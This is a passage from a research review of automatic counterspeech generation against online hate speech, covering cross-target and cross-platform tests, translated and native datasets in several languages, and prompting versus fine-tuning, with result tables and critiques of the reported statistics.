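Even attention recovered about a fifth of the lost specificity with contrastive search and over a third with beam search. With so few ratings, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. For targets seen in training, both methods made the contrastive-search replies less specific, so they seem most useful when the target is unfamiliar, though they cannot supply facts the model never learned.

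A third idea is to correct the drafts automatically. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 on drafts paired with their human corrections. Annotators then compared the 50 GPT-2 replies that this model changed most with the originals. They preferred the new version in 37 per cent of cases and the original in 19 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. The team did not try this on held-out targets, where the drafts probably need more correction.

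### Recognising counterspeech about a new group

Before anyone ran these tests, Mathew and colleagues ran an easier one on their YouTube comments, checking whether a classifier trained on two communities could recognise counterspeech about a third. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are counterspeech with the share of all counterspeech that the classifier finds. About half the comments are counterspeech, so guessing would score around 0.5.

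| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three communities | All three communities | 0.715 |
| Black people and Jews | LGBT people | 0.653 |
| Jews and LGBT people | Black people | 0.617 |
| LGBT people and Black people | Jews | 0.624 |

The classifier kept between 54 and 71 per cent of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. Having less training data may again explain part of the loss. The 0.715 may also be a little high because the team split the comments at random, so comments on the same video could appear in both the training and test data.

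Mathew and colleagues call the cross-community results comparable and see them as a way to avoid labelling new comments for every group. That seems fair for detecting counterspeech, but the results are weak evidence about generating it. A classifier can recognise "please take this down, this is hate speech" under any video without knowing anything about the people under attack. A model that writes replies needs to know enough about them to find the right facts and judge whether they are true.

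A classifier trained to tell the strategies apart scored 0.69 for hostile replies, 0.53 for facts and 0.45 for pointing out hypocrisy. Hostile replies scored highest partly because they were the most common, but also because insults look much the same whoever the author is defending. They are also the least useful of the replies, because counterspeech defined as non-aggressive excludes them.

The shares of other strategies also vary between the three communities. Facts make up 12 per cent of the strategy labels under videos attacking Jews and 3 per cent under those attacking Black people. Humour accounts for 17 per cent under videos attacking LGBT people and 9 per cent under the other two kinds. The comments that drew the most likes used warnings and denouncing under videos attacking Black people, common ground under those attacking Jews, and humour and pointing out hypocrisy under those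 attacking LGBT people. Likes come from whoever watched the video, so they are only a rough guide to what the groups themselves would want.

### People who belong to several targeted groups

Held-out tests treat each target as separate, but a Black woman may face abuse that combines racism and sexism. Among the 20 collections in their 2024 survey, Bonaldi and colleagues found such cases only in Multi-Target CONAN, which has just a few.

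The held-out experiments removed pairs about more than one target, because such a pair cannot be both in the training data and left out of it. This reduced the "other" category from 266 pairs to 157, so about 109 of the 5,003 pairs, or 2 per cent, involved more than one target. In some of these pairs, the hate speech may attack two separate groups, such as Jews and Muslims, rather than people who belong to both.

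Researchers could train a model on pairs of hate speech and counterspeech about women and other pairs about people of colour, then test it on hate speech against Black women. If the model only combined the two kinds of reply, it might miss a stereotype applied only to Black women. Someone would first have to write enough pairs for the test, ideally with an organisation that represents Black women.

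### No held-out tests yet with current models

All the generation results above come from GPT-2 and other models from the same period. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the held-out test with a current model.

Recent projects tend to train on as many datasets as possible. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on 36 English datasets, including CONAN and Multi-Target CONAN. Their nine main test sets cover detecting hate speech and finding or rewriting toxic passages, but not counterspeech.

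Current models were trained on far more text than GPT-2 about almost every group, so their responses may lose less specificity on a held-out target. Their training data may also include the public counterspeech datasets, in which case removing a target from the fine-tuning data would not make it new to them. There is some evidence that vagueness persisted after GPT-2. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* reports that the responses of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, could still lack specificity in 2024.

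A new test would need little computing time. Edman and colleagues trained their model on about 650,000 examples in roughly a day on a single processor. At that rate, the 3,129 pairs for one held-out target would take about seven minutes. The expensive part would be obtaining new hateful texts that the model cannot have seen and recruiting people who know the group well enough to judge the replies.

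## Tests on real posts and other platforms

Posts on Reddit or X look little like the short, invented texts in CONAN. The tests on held-out targets did not measure the effect of this difference, because their training and test texts came from the same collection. Very few experiments have trained a model on one kind of hate speech and tested it on another. In the most direct one, a model trained on invented hate speech got better automatic scores on real Reddit comments than a model trained on Reddit conversations.

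### How real posts differ

Real posts often depend on context a model does not have. In the Twitter collection by Mathew and colleagues, one user wrote "I hate Fat ppl bruhhhh ughhh", and someone replied that the user had once been fat. Another tweet blamed a tragedy on Muslim immigration, and the whole reply was "The guy was born in UK in 1995". That is a good answer for readers who know which tragedy and which man it refers to, but a model given only the tweet would have to guess.

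The earlier posts in a conversation matter too. Möhle and colleagues examined 20 German tweets that their classifier had correctly labelled as counterspeech, and judged that 12 could be mistaken for abuse if read without the earlier tweets.

Saha and colleagues removed about a sixth of the abusive Gab posts because they consisted of little but slurs, so CrowdCounter's posts are real but don't fully represent what a Gab user would see.

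Spelling, emojis and hashtags can also cause a model to make errors. Chung and Bright (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Robustness for Abuse Mitigation with Counterspeech*, asked ten people who deal with online abuse every day to write replies that a classifier would mislabel. The classifier mislabelled 47 per cent of the replies with emojis or hashtags, a higher rate than for any other kind.

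Length is less of a problem, at least for replies, since only 2 per cent of CONAN's English ones exceed Twitter's 280-character limit. Images are a bigger gap, because CONAN, CrowdCounter and the Gab and Reddit collections contain only text. A model trained on these datasets has no examples of hateful memes or of replies to them.

### An early test on 100 tweets

In 2019, Chung and colleagues, who built CONAN, tested its replies on real tweets by retrieving stored replies rather than generating new ones. They searched Twitter for phrases such as "stop Islam" and picked out 100 hateful tweets by hand. For each tweet, a program found the most similar entry in the English part of CONAN and returned its reply.

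The program measured similarity with tf-idf, a standard method in search engines that gives more weight to rare words. In its usual form, the weight of a word $t$ in a text $d$ is

$$w(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of texts that contain the word. If 80 of 100 texts contain "Muslims", each occurrence adds only 0.22. If five contain "veil", each occurrence adds 3.0. A tweet about veils will therefore match an entry about veils more closely than one that merely mentions Muslims.

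Three annotators rated 18 per cent of the replies as very relevant when the program searched only the original hateful texts and replies, and 27 per cent when it also searched two paraphrases of each hateful text. The paraphrases added no new replies, so the gain must have come from finding suitable replies already in CONAN that the program had missed because the tweets were worded differently from the original hateful texts.

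The team reports that the gain is statistically significant (p < 0.01). But a simple comparison of 18 and 27 out of 100 gives p ≈ 0.13, so their test may have counted each annotator's judgement as a separate result. These percentages are also a poor guide to how well a language model would do, because it can write a new reply when no stored one fits.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

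A direct test of transfer would involve training a model on one collection, such as CONAN, and testing it on posts from another, such as Gab. Most papers that use several collections don't do this. Saha and colleagues, for example, tested each model only on posts from the collection it was trained on. Flan-T5 scored 0.18 on METEOR for Gab, 0.19 for Reddit and 0.14 for CrowdCounter. These scores suggest that CrowdCounter's replies are the hardest to predict, but they don't show how a model trained on Gab would answer a CrowdCounter post.

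Other work mixes the sources or leaves out real posts. *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025) merged CONAN with replies from Twitter and trained classifiers to rate how effective a reply is. The best classifier scored an F1 of 0.96 on replies from both sources, but it was trained on both. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) describes a system meant for social media but tests it on Multi-Target CONAN.

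*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* comes closest to a direct test. The team fine-tuned one copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Multi-Target CONAN, another on 2,974 pairs from Qian and colleagues' Reddit collection, and a third on about 7,500 ordinary replies from political forums on Reddit. Most of those replies were presumably not counterspeech.

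The models then answered 128 toxic comments from five political forums on Reddit. The team chose comments that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Such comments are rude but do not necessarily attack a group.

The paper reports the results as regression coefficients, because most of its 36 setups combined several changes. Converting the coefficients back to the original scales gives these estimates for each change alone:

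| | No fine-tuning | Multi-Target CONAN | Qian's Reddit pairs | Ordinary Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the toxic comment | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Diversity of the replies | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Toxicity of the replies | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Multi-Target CONAN beat the Reddit pairs on all three measures, although its hateful texts are invented and the Reddit pairs come from the right platform. Both Reddit datasets include comments from the forum r/The_Donald. The kind of reply seems to have mattered more than the source of the hateful posts. The crowdworkers' habit of objecting to a word would explain both the low diversity and the low overlap with comments without that word.

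It may also explain part of the toxicity. A reply that asks someone to stop using a slur often repeats the slur, and Perspective may score the reply as toxic because of that word, whatever the reply's purpose.

These are automatic scores, and word overlap is a crude measure of relevance because a reply can score well by repeating an insult. People rated only seven of the 36 setups: the original Llama and six that adapted replies to the community, the conversation or the user. They did not rate the model trained only on Multi-Target CONAN or the one trained only on Qian's Reddit pairs, both of which were given only the toxic comment. The paper also gives the size of Multi-Target CONAN as 500 pairs instead of 5,003, so it is unclear how much of it the team used.

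No published study appears to have trained a generator on each of CONAN, Gab, Reddit and CrowdCounter in turn and tested it on the others. The test on 128 comments is some evidence that invented hate speech can be useful training data, but it is too small and indirect to settle the question.

### Replies to abused footballers

Chung and Bright had people judge the replies. They collected more than three million tweets sent to players in England's Premier League, found 4,556 abusive ones and gathered 6,956 replies to them. They then fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on a mixture of these tweets, three expert-based collections and the crowdsourced replies from Gab and Reddit.

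Three people from an organisation that deals with online abuse rated 40 replies per target from each model. They scored each reply 0 if it was unusable, 1 if it needed small changes and 2 if they could use it unchanged. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference replies.

| | Footballers | Average of six other targets |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5: usable unchanged | 10% | 34% |
| T5: usable unchanged | 3% | 31% |
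| Flan-T5: average usability (0–2) | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| T5: average usability (0–2) | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Flan-T5: ROUGE-L | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| T5: ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The percentages for footballers amount to four replies out of 40 for Flan-T5 and one out of 40 for T5. Yet the replies for footballers overlapped most with the reference answers, which were real replies from football fans. One reference began "Hold Dat. lol" and told the abuser that he knew nothing about football. A model can imitate that style well without producing anything an NGO would post.

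The abuse also differs from that in the other collections. A tweet that calls a defender useless makes no claim about a group, so a model cannot answer it with the arguments it has learned for defending Muslims or women.

The models had trained on other football tweets, so this was not a test of transfer. Even with real replies added to their training data, they did not produce usable answers to real abuse.

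The team's classifiers provide some evidence about transfer, but only for recognising counterspeech. The team trained one classifier only on football tweets and another on all five collections. On football tweets, the first scored an F1 of 0.61 and the second 0.62, so the expert and crowdsourced pairs added almost nothing. On a test set drawn from all five collections, they scored 0.70 and 0.76 respectively, so the classifier trained only on fans' replies could recognise much of the counterspeech written for datasets. However, that test was fairly easy because many of the examples that were not counterspeech were hateful texts or sentences from how-to guides.

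Chung and Bright also retrained the classifier on the replies written to fool it. After the first round of retraining, its F1 on similar replies rose from 0.37 to 0.80, but on football tweets it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, so these replies could not replace real posts as training data.

### When the hatred is implied

A post can express hatred without stating the belief behind it. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post in which someone hopes that all LGBT people die of AIDS. The post implies that they all carry the disease, and a reply that only condemns the wish does not address that belief.

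Once someone has identified the stereotype, a reply can answer it in several ways. *Beyond Denouncing Hate* (2023) uses the stereotype that women are shallow as an example. A reply can point out that many men are shallow too, that many women are profound, or that there have been women philosophers and scientists. It can also explain how sexism has sustained the stereotype.

Expert-based datasets contain few examples of implicit hatred. Damo and colleagues labelled 496 hateful texts from an extension of Multi-Target CONAN. Among the English texts with a stereotype, they found 434 explicit cases and 41 implicit ones. The share is uncertain, because annotators called 9 per cent of these texts implicit in English, 16 per cent in the Italian translation and 36 per cent in the Spanish one. Translation may have softened some of the wording, but the annotators probably also used different standards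 for what counts as implicit.

The team then tested whether extra information would help a model write a better reply. They tried four prompts, which contained:

- the hateful text alone;
- the text and a short statement of the stereotype;
- the text and labels for how explicit the message was, how widely it generalised and what kind of trait it gave the group;
- the text, the statement and the labels.

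Ministral, a small open model, wrote replies to 25 texts. Three English speakers each scored the replies from 1 to 5 and chose a favourite for each text, giving 75 votes in total.

| | Text alone | With statement | With labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 4.31 | 3.96 | 4.87 | 4.83 |
| Likely effectiveness | 3.37 | 3.09 | 4.33 | 4.40 |
| Factuality | 2.81 | 2.37 | 4.08 | 4.39 |
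| Favourite | 6 | 2 | 25 | 42 |

The labels helped a lot, but the statement alone did not. The second result is surprising because the statement spells out the belief the reply has to answer. Perhaps the longer prompts also led the model to write longer replies with more facts, which raters tend to reward. In the example Damo and colleagues give, the reply written with both kinds of information is much longer than the one written from the text alone.

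Other language models generally rated replies to implicit stereotypes lower than replies to explicit ones, and the labels improved both. But people had supplied the labels and checked the statements. A system on a real platform would have to infer the labels and statements itself, which is the hard part of answering an implicit post.

### Collecting real replies instead

Crawled replies are varied and answer real posts, but it is hard to find enough good ones. Möhle and colleagues followed 12 German-speaking politicians, journalists and activists who attract a lot of abuse, and collected 85,942 tweets in ten days. In a random sample of conversations, 7.4 per cent of the tweets were counterspeech. At that rate, someone would have to read about 55,000 tweets to find as many replies as the operators wrote for CONAN.

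The team tried two filters to improve the odds. One kept only conversations that contained a word from a list of 11,295 abusive terms, and the other kept those in which a classifier had found counterspeech. The team had trained the classifier on English Reddit comments, so the tweets differed from its training data in both platform and language. Möhle then labelled tweets from 200 conversations per method.

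| | Counterspeech per 810 tweets | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 | 46–76 |
| Keyword filter | 82 | 65–100 |
| Classifier filter | 86 | 69–103 |

Because the intervals overlap, Möhle and colleagues concluded that neither filter found significantly more counterspeech than random sampling. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. A rough calculation from the same figures gives the classifier a gain of 25 tweets over random sampling, with an interval of about 3 to 48, and the keywords a gain of 21, with an interval of about −2 to 45. The true intervals are probably wider, because tweets in the same conversation resemble each other. The filters may well help a little, but even if they raised the share of counterspeech from 7 to 11 per cent, people would still have to read about nine tweets to find one that contains it.

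The classifier labelled 366 tweets as counterspeech, but only 77 of them were. Many of the others attacked someone or disagreed with an opinion. Real counterspeech often does this too, which makes filtering hard.

Labelling whole accounts is faster than labelling individual posts. *Countering hate on social media* (2020) gathered over nine million German tweets from members of a hate group and of a movement that opposed it. The team labelled each tweet by its author's side, so any tweet from a member of the opposing movement counts as counterspeech, whatever its topic. That may be good enough to train a classifier, but a generator would also learn from the irrelevant tweets.

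Crawled replies are also often hostile, as the YouTube comments were, though this varies. Only 7 per cent of the replies to abused footballers were abusive, but the team had dropped replies of fewer than ten words, which may have removed many plain insults. Of the remaining replies, 34 per cent agreed with the abuse.

People can rewrite the hostile replies. For *DisCGen* (2023), a team crawled 14 Reddit forums and rewrote any counterspeech that was offensive or in the first person. Bonaldi and colleagues count just 250 pieces of counterspeech in the resulting 3,900 pairs. The team chose not to train its counterspeech detector on Multi-Target CONAN's replies because they lacked the "natural diversity" of real ones, but rewriting removes some of the slang and personal detail that made the real replies natural.

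Even a good crawled dataset may be hard for other researchers to use. Möhle and colleagues released only tweet identifiers, so their dataset will shrink like other crawled ones. Chung and Bright could not release the football tweets at all because of their institution's privacy rules.

### Is invented hate speech good enough?

Saha and colleagues write that a generator built on invented hate speech "cannot be deployed on actual social media platforms". They give no experiment to support this, and they train and test only within the same collection. The claim is too strong, because the model trained on Multi-Target CONAN did reasonably well on Reddit by automatic measures, and an operator who corrects every draft can use a system that would be unsafe on its own.

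Success on invented texts is weak evidence that a model will do well on real posts. Invented texts contain few implied claims, hardly any slang and no earlier conversation, so a model can score well on them without having to work out what a post means.

Invented texts still have advantages besides protecting operators and covering every common accusation. Bonaldi and colleagues point out that simple, stereotyped examples are less likely to teach a model to write convincing hate speech. This matters for methods such as Fanton's, in which the model also drafts the hateful texts. Real posts also belong to people who may dispute the label "abusive", so Chung and Bright gave the people writing replies for them statements written by a language model instead of labelled tweets.

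Most of these reasons apply to publishing a large training set and are weaker for a test set, which can be small and stay with the team that collected it. A team could train on expert-written pairs, have operators judge the replies to a few hundred recent posts from each platform, and publish only the ratings. The operators should see the conversation around each post, since they might not recognise a good reply without it either.

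## Collections in languages other than English

A team that needs counterspeech in a new language can machine-translate an English collection, pay professionals to correct the translation, or ask native speakers to write new replies. Machine translation costs very little, while new replies require good writers, whom CONAN's team also found scarce. In experiments with Basque, Spanish, Bengali and Hindi, models trained on uncorrected translations usually wrote worse replies than models trained on corrected or native data. Even after the language is corrected, the translated pairs still contain accusations and facts from the country where they were collected.

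### Correcting translations into Basque and Spanish

In *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation*, Bengoetxea, Chung and colleagues (2024) used Google's translation service to turn all 6,654 English pairs in CONAN into Spanish and Basque. Professional translators, all native speakers, then corrected both versions. About 42 per cent of the English pairs were themselves translations from French or Italian.

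| Share that translators changed | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 22% | 51% |
| Replies | 16% | 89% |

Basque has no known living relatives and adds endings to words where English uses separate words. The 89 per cent includes many tiny corrections, such as changing "islam" to "islama". Other corrections fixed errors in meaning. In one reply, the software had translated the "free" in "free from conflict" as *doan*, which means free of charge.

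The team then fine-tuned mT5, a Google model pretrained on text in 101 languages. They trained one version on the uncorrected translations, another on the corrected ones, and a third on only the English pairs. The third version then generated replies to Spanish or Basque texts. Two linguists rated 20 replies per version from 1 to 5. BLEU scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | BLEU | Related to the hateful text | Specific | Grammatical |
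|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, uncorrected | 7.9 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 3.78 |
| Spanish, corrected | 11.2 | 3.61 | 3.31 | 4.33 |
| English only, tested in Spanish | 10.0 | 3.20 | 2.90 | 4.08 |
| Basque, uncorrected | 4.6 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 3.75 |
| Basque, corrected | 6.5 | 3.13 | 3.08 | 4.03 |
| English only, tested in Basque | 2.8 | 1.85 | 1.53 | 4.43 |

Training on corrected data gave the most relevant and specific replies in both languages. For Spanish, training on English alone worked better than training on uncorrected Spanish. In Basque, the English-trained model wrote the most grammatical sentences of the three, but they rarely answered the hateful text. For example, it replied to a claim about suicide bombings by saying that British Muslims give more to charity than other religious groups. The reply contained a bracketed reminder to add a link to the statistics, so the model had probably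 memorised it from CONAN.

The benefit of correction is easier to believe for Basque than for Spanish. Translators changed 89 per cent of the Basque replies and only 16 per cent of the Spanish ones, yet BLEU rose by about 40 per cent in both languages. Light corrections, often to grammatical gender, also seem unlikely to explain why the Spanish rating for relatedness rose from 2.30 to 3.61. The team used a single random seed, so part of the Spanish gain may come from a lucky training run.

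BLEU also understates the quality of the Basque output, because a wrong ending makes the whole word count as a mismatch. The human ratings avoid this problem, but one of the published averages seems to be wrong. Bengoetxea and colleagues give corrected Basque an overall rating of 3.85, close to Spanish at 3.84, but the five ratings behind the Basque figure average 3.36.

A model can also draft counterspeech directly in the new language. For CATCH-ME, Bonaldi and colleagues measured how much work this left for the NGO operators and fact-checkers in each of five languages.

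| | English | Spanish | Italian | Maltese | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTER (share of text edited) | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Seconds per message | 286 | 96 | 68 | 140 | 221 |
| Repetition rate before editing | 6.2 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Repetition rate after editing | 3.4 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

They suggest that Polish and Maltese needed so much editing because models write these languages less well. That may be part of the reason, but English needed about as much editing. The Spanish and Italian reviewers changed the least and left the most repetition, so a low HTER may reflect lenient reviewers as much as good drafts. The times are harder to compare because they include dialogues that people wrote by hand, and the mix of methods may differ between languages.

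### ML-MTCONAN-KN and its shared task

ML-MTCONAN-KN supplies facts along with each pair. Its design is based on a small English test set by Chung and colleagues, who had an expert write replies using passages from news and Wikipedia. For each reply, a program supplied five sentences drawn from 1.3 million news articles and 28,595 Wikipedia articles. According to Guerini's repository, the test set has 195 pairs, far too few to train a model. To build a larger set, the team would have had to record what NGO operators looked up as they wrote, which the team expected to take several months.

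The newer dataset keeps the five background sentences, though only some of them are relevant to the reply. It has 596 hateful texts from Multi-Target CONAN, which attack Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, people of colour or women. Each text has a new reply, and the set is in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish, for a total of 2,384 items. According to Dinkar and colleagues, people wrote the replies, and translators corrected machine translations of both the texts and the replies. They trace the hateful texts to the 195-pair set, but this is probably a mistake, because that older set is too small and has no category for migrants.

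The dataset's makers used it for a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same test. The results appeared at a workshop in January 2025. For each language, teams received 396 pairs for training and 100 for development, then had five days to answer 100 new hateful texts. They could enter up to three sets of replies and use any model or data, including the Basque and Spanish versions of CONAN. They could also ignore the background sentences and find their own.

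The entrants' methods varied in how much computing power they needed. A team called RSSN used lightweight transformers, which are small language models that need little. In their survey, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) single out Bennie and colleagues, who combined multilingual data with optimisation techniques, for robust results in Basque.

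The organisers ranked the entries in each language mainly by the scores of a language-model judge. This ranking shows which Basque replies the judge scored highest, but not whether the best Basque replies were as good as the best Spanish ones. It also does not isolate the effect of the training data, since teams chose their own data and models. A judge may also be less reliable outside English. The *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* include a Chinese collection, presented as the first in an East Asian language. Its creators found limits to this kind of judging in Chinese.

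### New writing in Bengali and Hindi

For *Low-Resource Counterspeech Generation for Indic Languages*, Das, Pandey and colleagues (2024) had native speakers answer real abusive posts, mostly tweets. The 11 writers, seven Hindi speakers and four Bengali speakers, were students and language-technology researchers aged 24 to 30. They studied 20 example replies, practised on ten posts and then answered 20 posts a week, for three rupees (about four US cents) a reply. As in CrowdCounter, the list of strategies included warnings, humour and empathy but not facts.

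The team collected 2,460 pairs in Bengali and 2,602 in Hindi. The abusive posts vary more in wording than the hateful texts in Multi-Target CONAN, with a diversity score of 0.80 against 0.52. The replies vary slightly less than those in Multi-Target CONAN, at 0.68 against 0.72. Some of the Bengali and Hindi replies resemble the crowdworkers' replies to Gab posts. For example, one Hindi writer answered a religious insult by asking whether vulgar words were good for society.

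Das and colleagues compared this native data with two kinds of uncorrected machine translation. They translated Multi-Target CONAN into both languages, and they also translated the Hindi pairs into Bengali and the Bengali pairs into Hindi. Annotators then judged 50 replies from each model. These are the results for mT5:

| Training data | Bengali: suitableness (1–5) | Bengali: would use | Hindi: suitableness (1–5) | Hindi: would use |
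|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native pairs | 3.65 | 90% | 3.47 | 92% |
| Translated from the other Indian language | 2.17 | 54% | 3.46 | 58% |
| Translated from English | 1.16 | 12% | 1.25 | 16% |

Translations from English were almost useless for training, even though the English collection is about twice the size of either native one. Nearly every model did best when trained on native data. The exception was a version of mT5 already adapted to Hindi, which scored higher for suitableness with translated Bengali pairs (3.86) than with native Hindi ones (2.75).

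High ratings could also hide severe repetition. Annotators would have used 90 per cent of the Bengali replies from BLOOM, a multilingual model, but these scored only 0.014 for diversity, which means BLOOM gave almost the same answer every time.

A small amount of native data made a large difference to the models trained on translations. The figures below are mT5's ROUGE-1 scores in Bengali, which measure how many single words a reply shares with the reference.

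| Native pairs added | Translated from English | Translated from Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.171 | 0.162 |
| 200 | 0.178 | 0.177 |

Training on the full native set, about 1,700 pairs, also gave 0.178. Das and colleagues therefore recommend starting with translated data and adding a small native set. That would avoid writing most of the native pairs, but the experiment did not include a model trained on the 200 native pairs alone, so it cannot rule out that the translated pairs contributed very little. Word-overlap scores also rise when a model picks up the writers' stock phrases, and 200 examples may be enough for it to learn them.

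### Does a related language help?

Das and colleagues conclude that transfer works better within a language family. Bengali and Hindi are both Indo-Aryan languages that usually put the verb at the end of the sentence, and their speakers share more cultural background with each other than with English speakers.

However, the Hindi and Bengali pairs share a collection method as well as a language family. The same team collected both from real posts and gave the writers the same instructions. The English pairs, by contrast, contain invented hate speech and replies that mostly began as GPT-2 drafts. A model trained on translated Hindi pairs had therefore already learned the style of reply used in the Bengali test set. To separate the effects of language family and collection method, the team could ask native writers to answer English-language posts from India under the same instructions, then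 translate those pairs into Bengali.

The Basque and Spanish experiment is better controlled in this respect because every language has the same pairs. Its results are also better in the language closer to English, but Spanish has other advantages over Basque. Spanish probably makes up far more of mT5's pretraining text, and the translation service made fewer mistakes in it.

Training on several languages together brought little benefit in either study. When Bengoetxea and colleagues combined English, Spanish and Basque, BLEU rose from 9.8 to 10.8 in English, barely changed in Spanish and did not improve in Basque. The repetition rate of the English replies also rose, from 5.7 to 8.9. Combining Bengali and Hindi lowered the suitableness score of mT5's replies from 3.65 to 3.14 in Bengali and from 3.47 to 3.38 in Hindi, even though the two languages are related. A team that already has a few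 thousand native pairs therefore has little reason to add another language, unless it wants one model for both.

### What translation cannot supply

A Bengali post in the data threatens a final reckoning with "Malauns", an offensive word for Hindus. Multi-Target CONAN has no category for Hindus, so a translation of it would be unlikely to include a reply to this threat. After training on translated Hindi pairs, mT5 generated a warning to the post's author that *not* using such words could lead to more violence. With 200 native Bengali pairs added, it generated a request to avoid harsh language because such language harms the country. The second reply makes sense but still does not mention Hindus or the threat.

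Caste raises the same problem for a whole group of targets. India reserves some university places for people from disadvantaged castes, and a hateful post might claim that these students are too stupid to deserve them. None of Multi-Target CONAN's main categories is a caste group, so translating all 5,003 pairs into Hindi would provide few or no replies to this claim. A translated reply about racism might have a suitable tone, but a good reply also needs facts about caste discrimination and how the reserved places work. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe a collection by Sahoo and colleagues in Hindi and Indian English that is based on the Indian context. People checked its machine translations for cultural accuracy as well as grammar.

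Even when a target exists in both countries, facts about it in one may not apply in the other. Some English dialogues in CATCH-ME mention PIP, a British disability benefit. Bonaldi and colleagues encouraged reviewers of the translations to explain such references so that a Polish reader, for instance, could follow the argument, but a fact about British benefits is still not evidence about Polish ones. The team also found few NGO reports in Polish, Spanish or Italian, so they added translated English material, but only where it was not specific to one country.

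Maltese had no dedicated fact-checking sources, so the experts worked from English articles. This is workable in Malta, where many people also speak English, but the articles may not cover the false claims that circulate there.

*How do we counter dangerous speech in Italy?* introduces AmnestyCounterHS, a set of Facebook comments in which activists and other users respond to news headlines. Native speakers also wrote CONAN's Italian replies, but in response to invented texts. The Facebook comments show which arguments Italians choose when they react to actual news, though a model would need the headline to interpret many of them.

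### Describing the stereotype in Spanish and Italian

Damo and colleagues took their 496 English texts from ML-MTCONAN-KN, so they could run the same test on the Spanish and Italian versions. Native speakers labelled the texts separately in each language. The prompts again contained either the text alone or the text with a statement of the stereotype, labels describing it, or both.

The labels helped in both languages, as they had in English. Three native speakers per language rated Ministral's replies, with these results:

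| | Text alone | With statement | With labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish: specificity | 3.03 | 3.11 | 4.31 | 4.12 |
| Spanish: likely effectiveness | 3.08 | 3.12 | 4.19 | 4.21 |
| Spanish: favourite (of 75 votes) | 3 | 8 | 31 | 33 |
| Italian: specificity | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.87 |
| Italian: likely effectiveness | 3.45 | 3.16 | 4.04 | 4.67 |
| Italian: favourite (of 75 votes) | 2 | 0 | 15 | 58 |

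The statement alone again made little difference. Adding it to the labels clearly helped in Italian but barely helped in Spanish. Llamantino, built for Italian, and Salamandra, built for Spanish, both scored below the general-purpose Llama when language models rated replies written with both the statement and the labels.

The labels can also mislead a model. One Italian text uses an obscene insult for women who want an abortion. When given both kinds of information, Ministral replied that such women are not automatically "criminals", an accusation the text does not make. The model probably took the word from the label for that kind of trait, "moral and criminal threat". The rest of the reply cites the UN and describes the circumstances behind many abortions, but includes nothing specific to Italy.

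Damo and colleagues conclude that the method transfers between languages. Their results support this for Spanish and Italian translations, which contain the same accusations as the English originals. Original posts by Italian users would be a harder test, because annotators would first have to identify stereotypes that the English collection may not contain.

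## Large language models given few or no examples

A general-purpose language model can now answer a hateful post without any training on counterspeech, so an NGO can get a draft even if it has no training pairs. The drafts are usually fluent and polite, but many are generic, and the methods that make them more specific still need examples, documents or human labels. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters or from OpenAI models released by 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

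Such drafts can even beat the replies in a well-known dataset. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, 26 volunteers rated nine replies to each of ten hateful texts from Multi-Target CONAN. They judged the dataset's own replies effective 18 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 66 per cent for four models that saw only the hateful text. This comparison includes just ten replies from the dataset, and the raters were not NGO operators. They also gave the models higher marks for factual content, which may have influenced their other judgements. Still, if a model's unaided replies are better than those in the training data, fine-tuning on that data could make its replies worse.

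### Prompting or fine-tuning?

Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026), in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, found some evidence of this. They tested six models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to run on its own equipment. They pooled 11,651 pairs from CONAN and three related datasets, and kept a tenth for testing. The table gives averages across the six models. The composite score combines diversity, novelty, low toxicity and two measures of similarity to the reference replies.

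| | Diversity | Novelty | Toxicity | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.651 | 0.825 | 0.046 | 3.04 |
| One example | 0.704 | 0.808 | 0.052 | 3.29 |
| 20 examples | 0.748 | 0.804 | 0.075 | 2.89 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.748 | 0.780 | 0.098 | 2.51 |

Fine-tuning came last overall, and its replies were twice as toxic as zero-shot replies, though zero-shot toxicity was low. Muhammad and colleagues noticed that some of the fine-tuned replies sounded confrontational. Prompting with one example gave the best composite score, but zero-shot prompting ranks first without the two similarity measures. The averages include two tiny models that often wrote nonsense, and the team fine-tuned only briefly.

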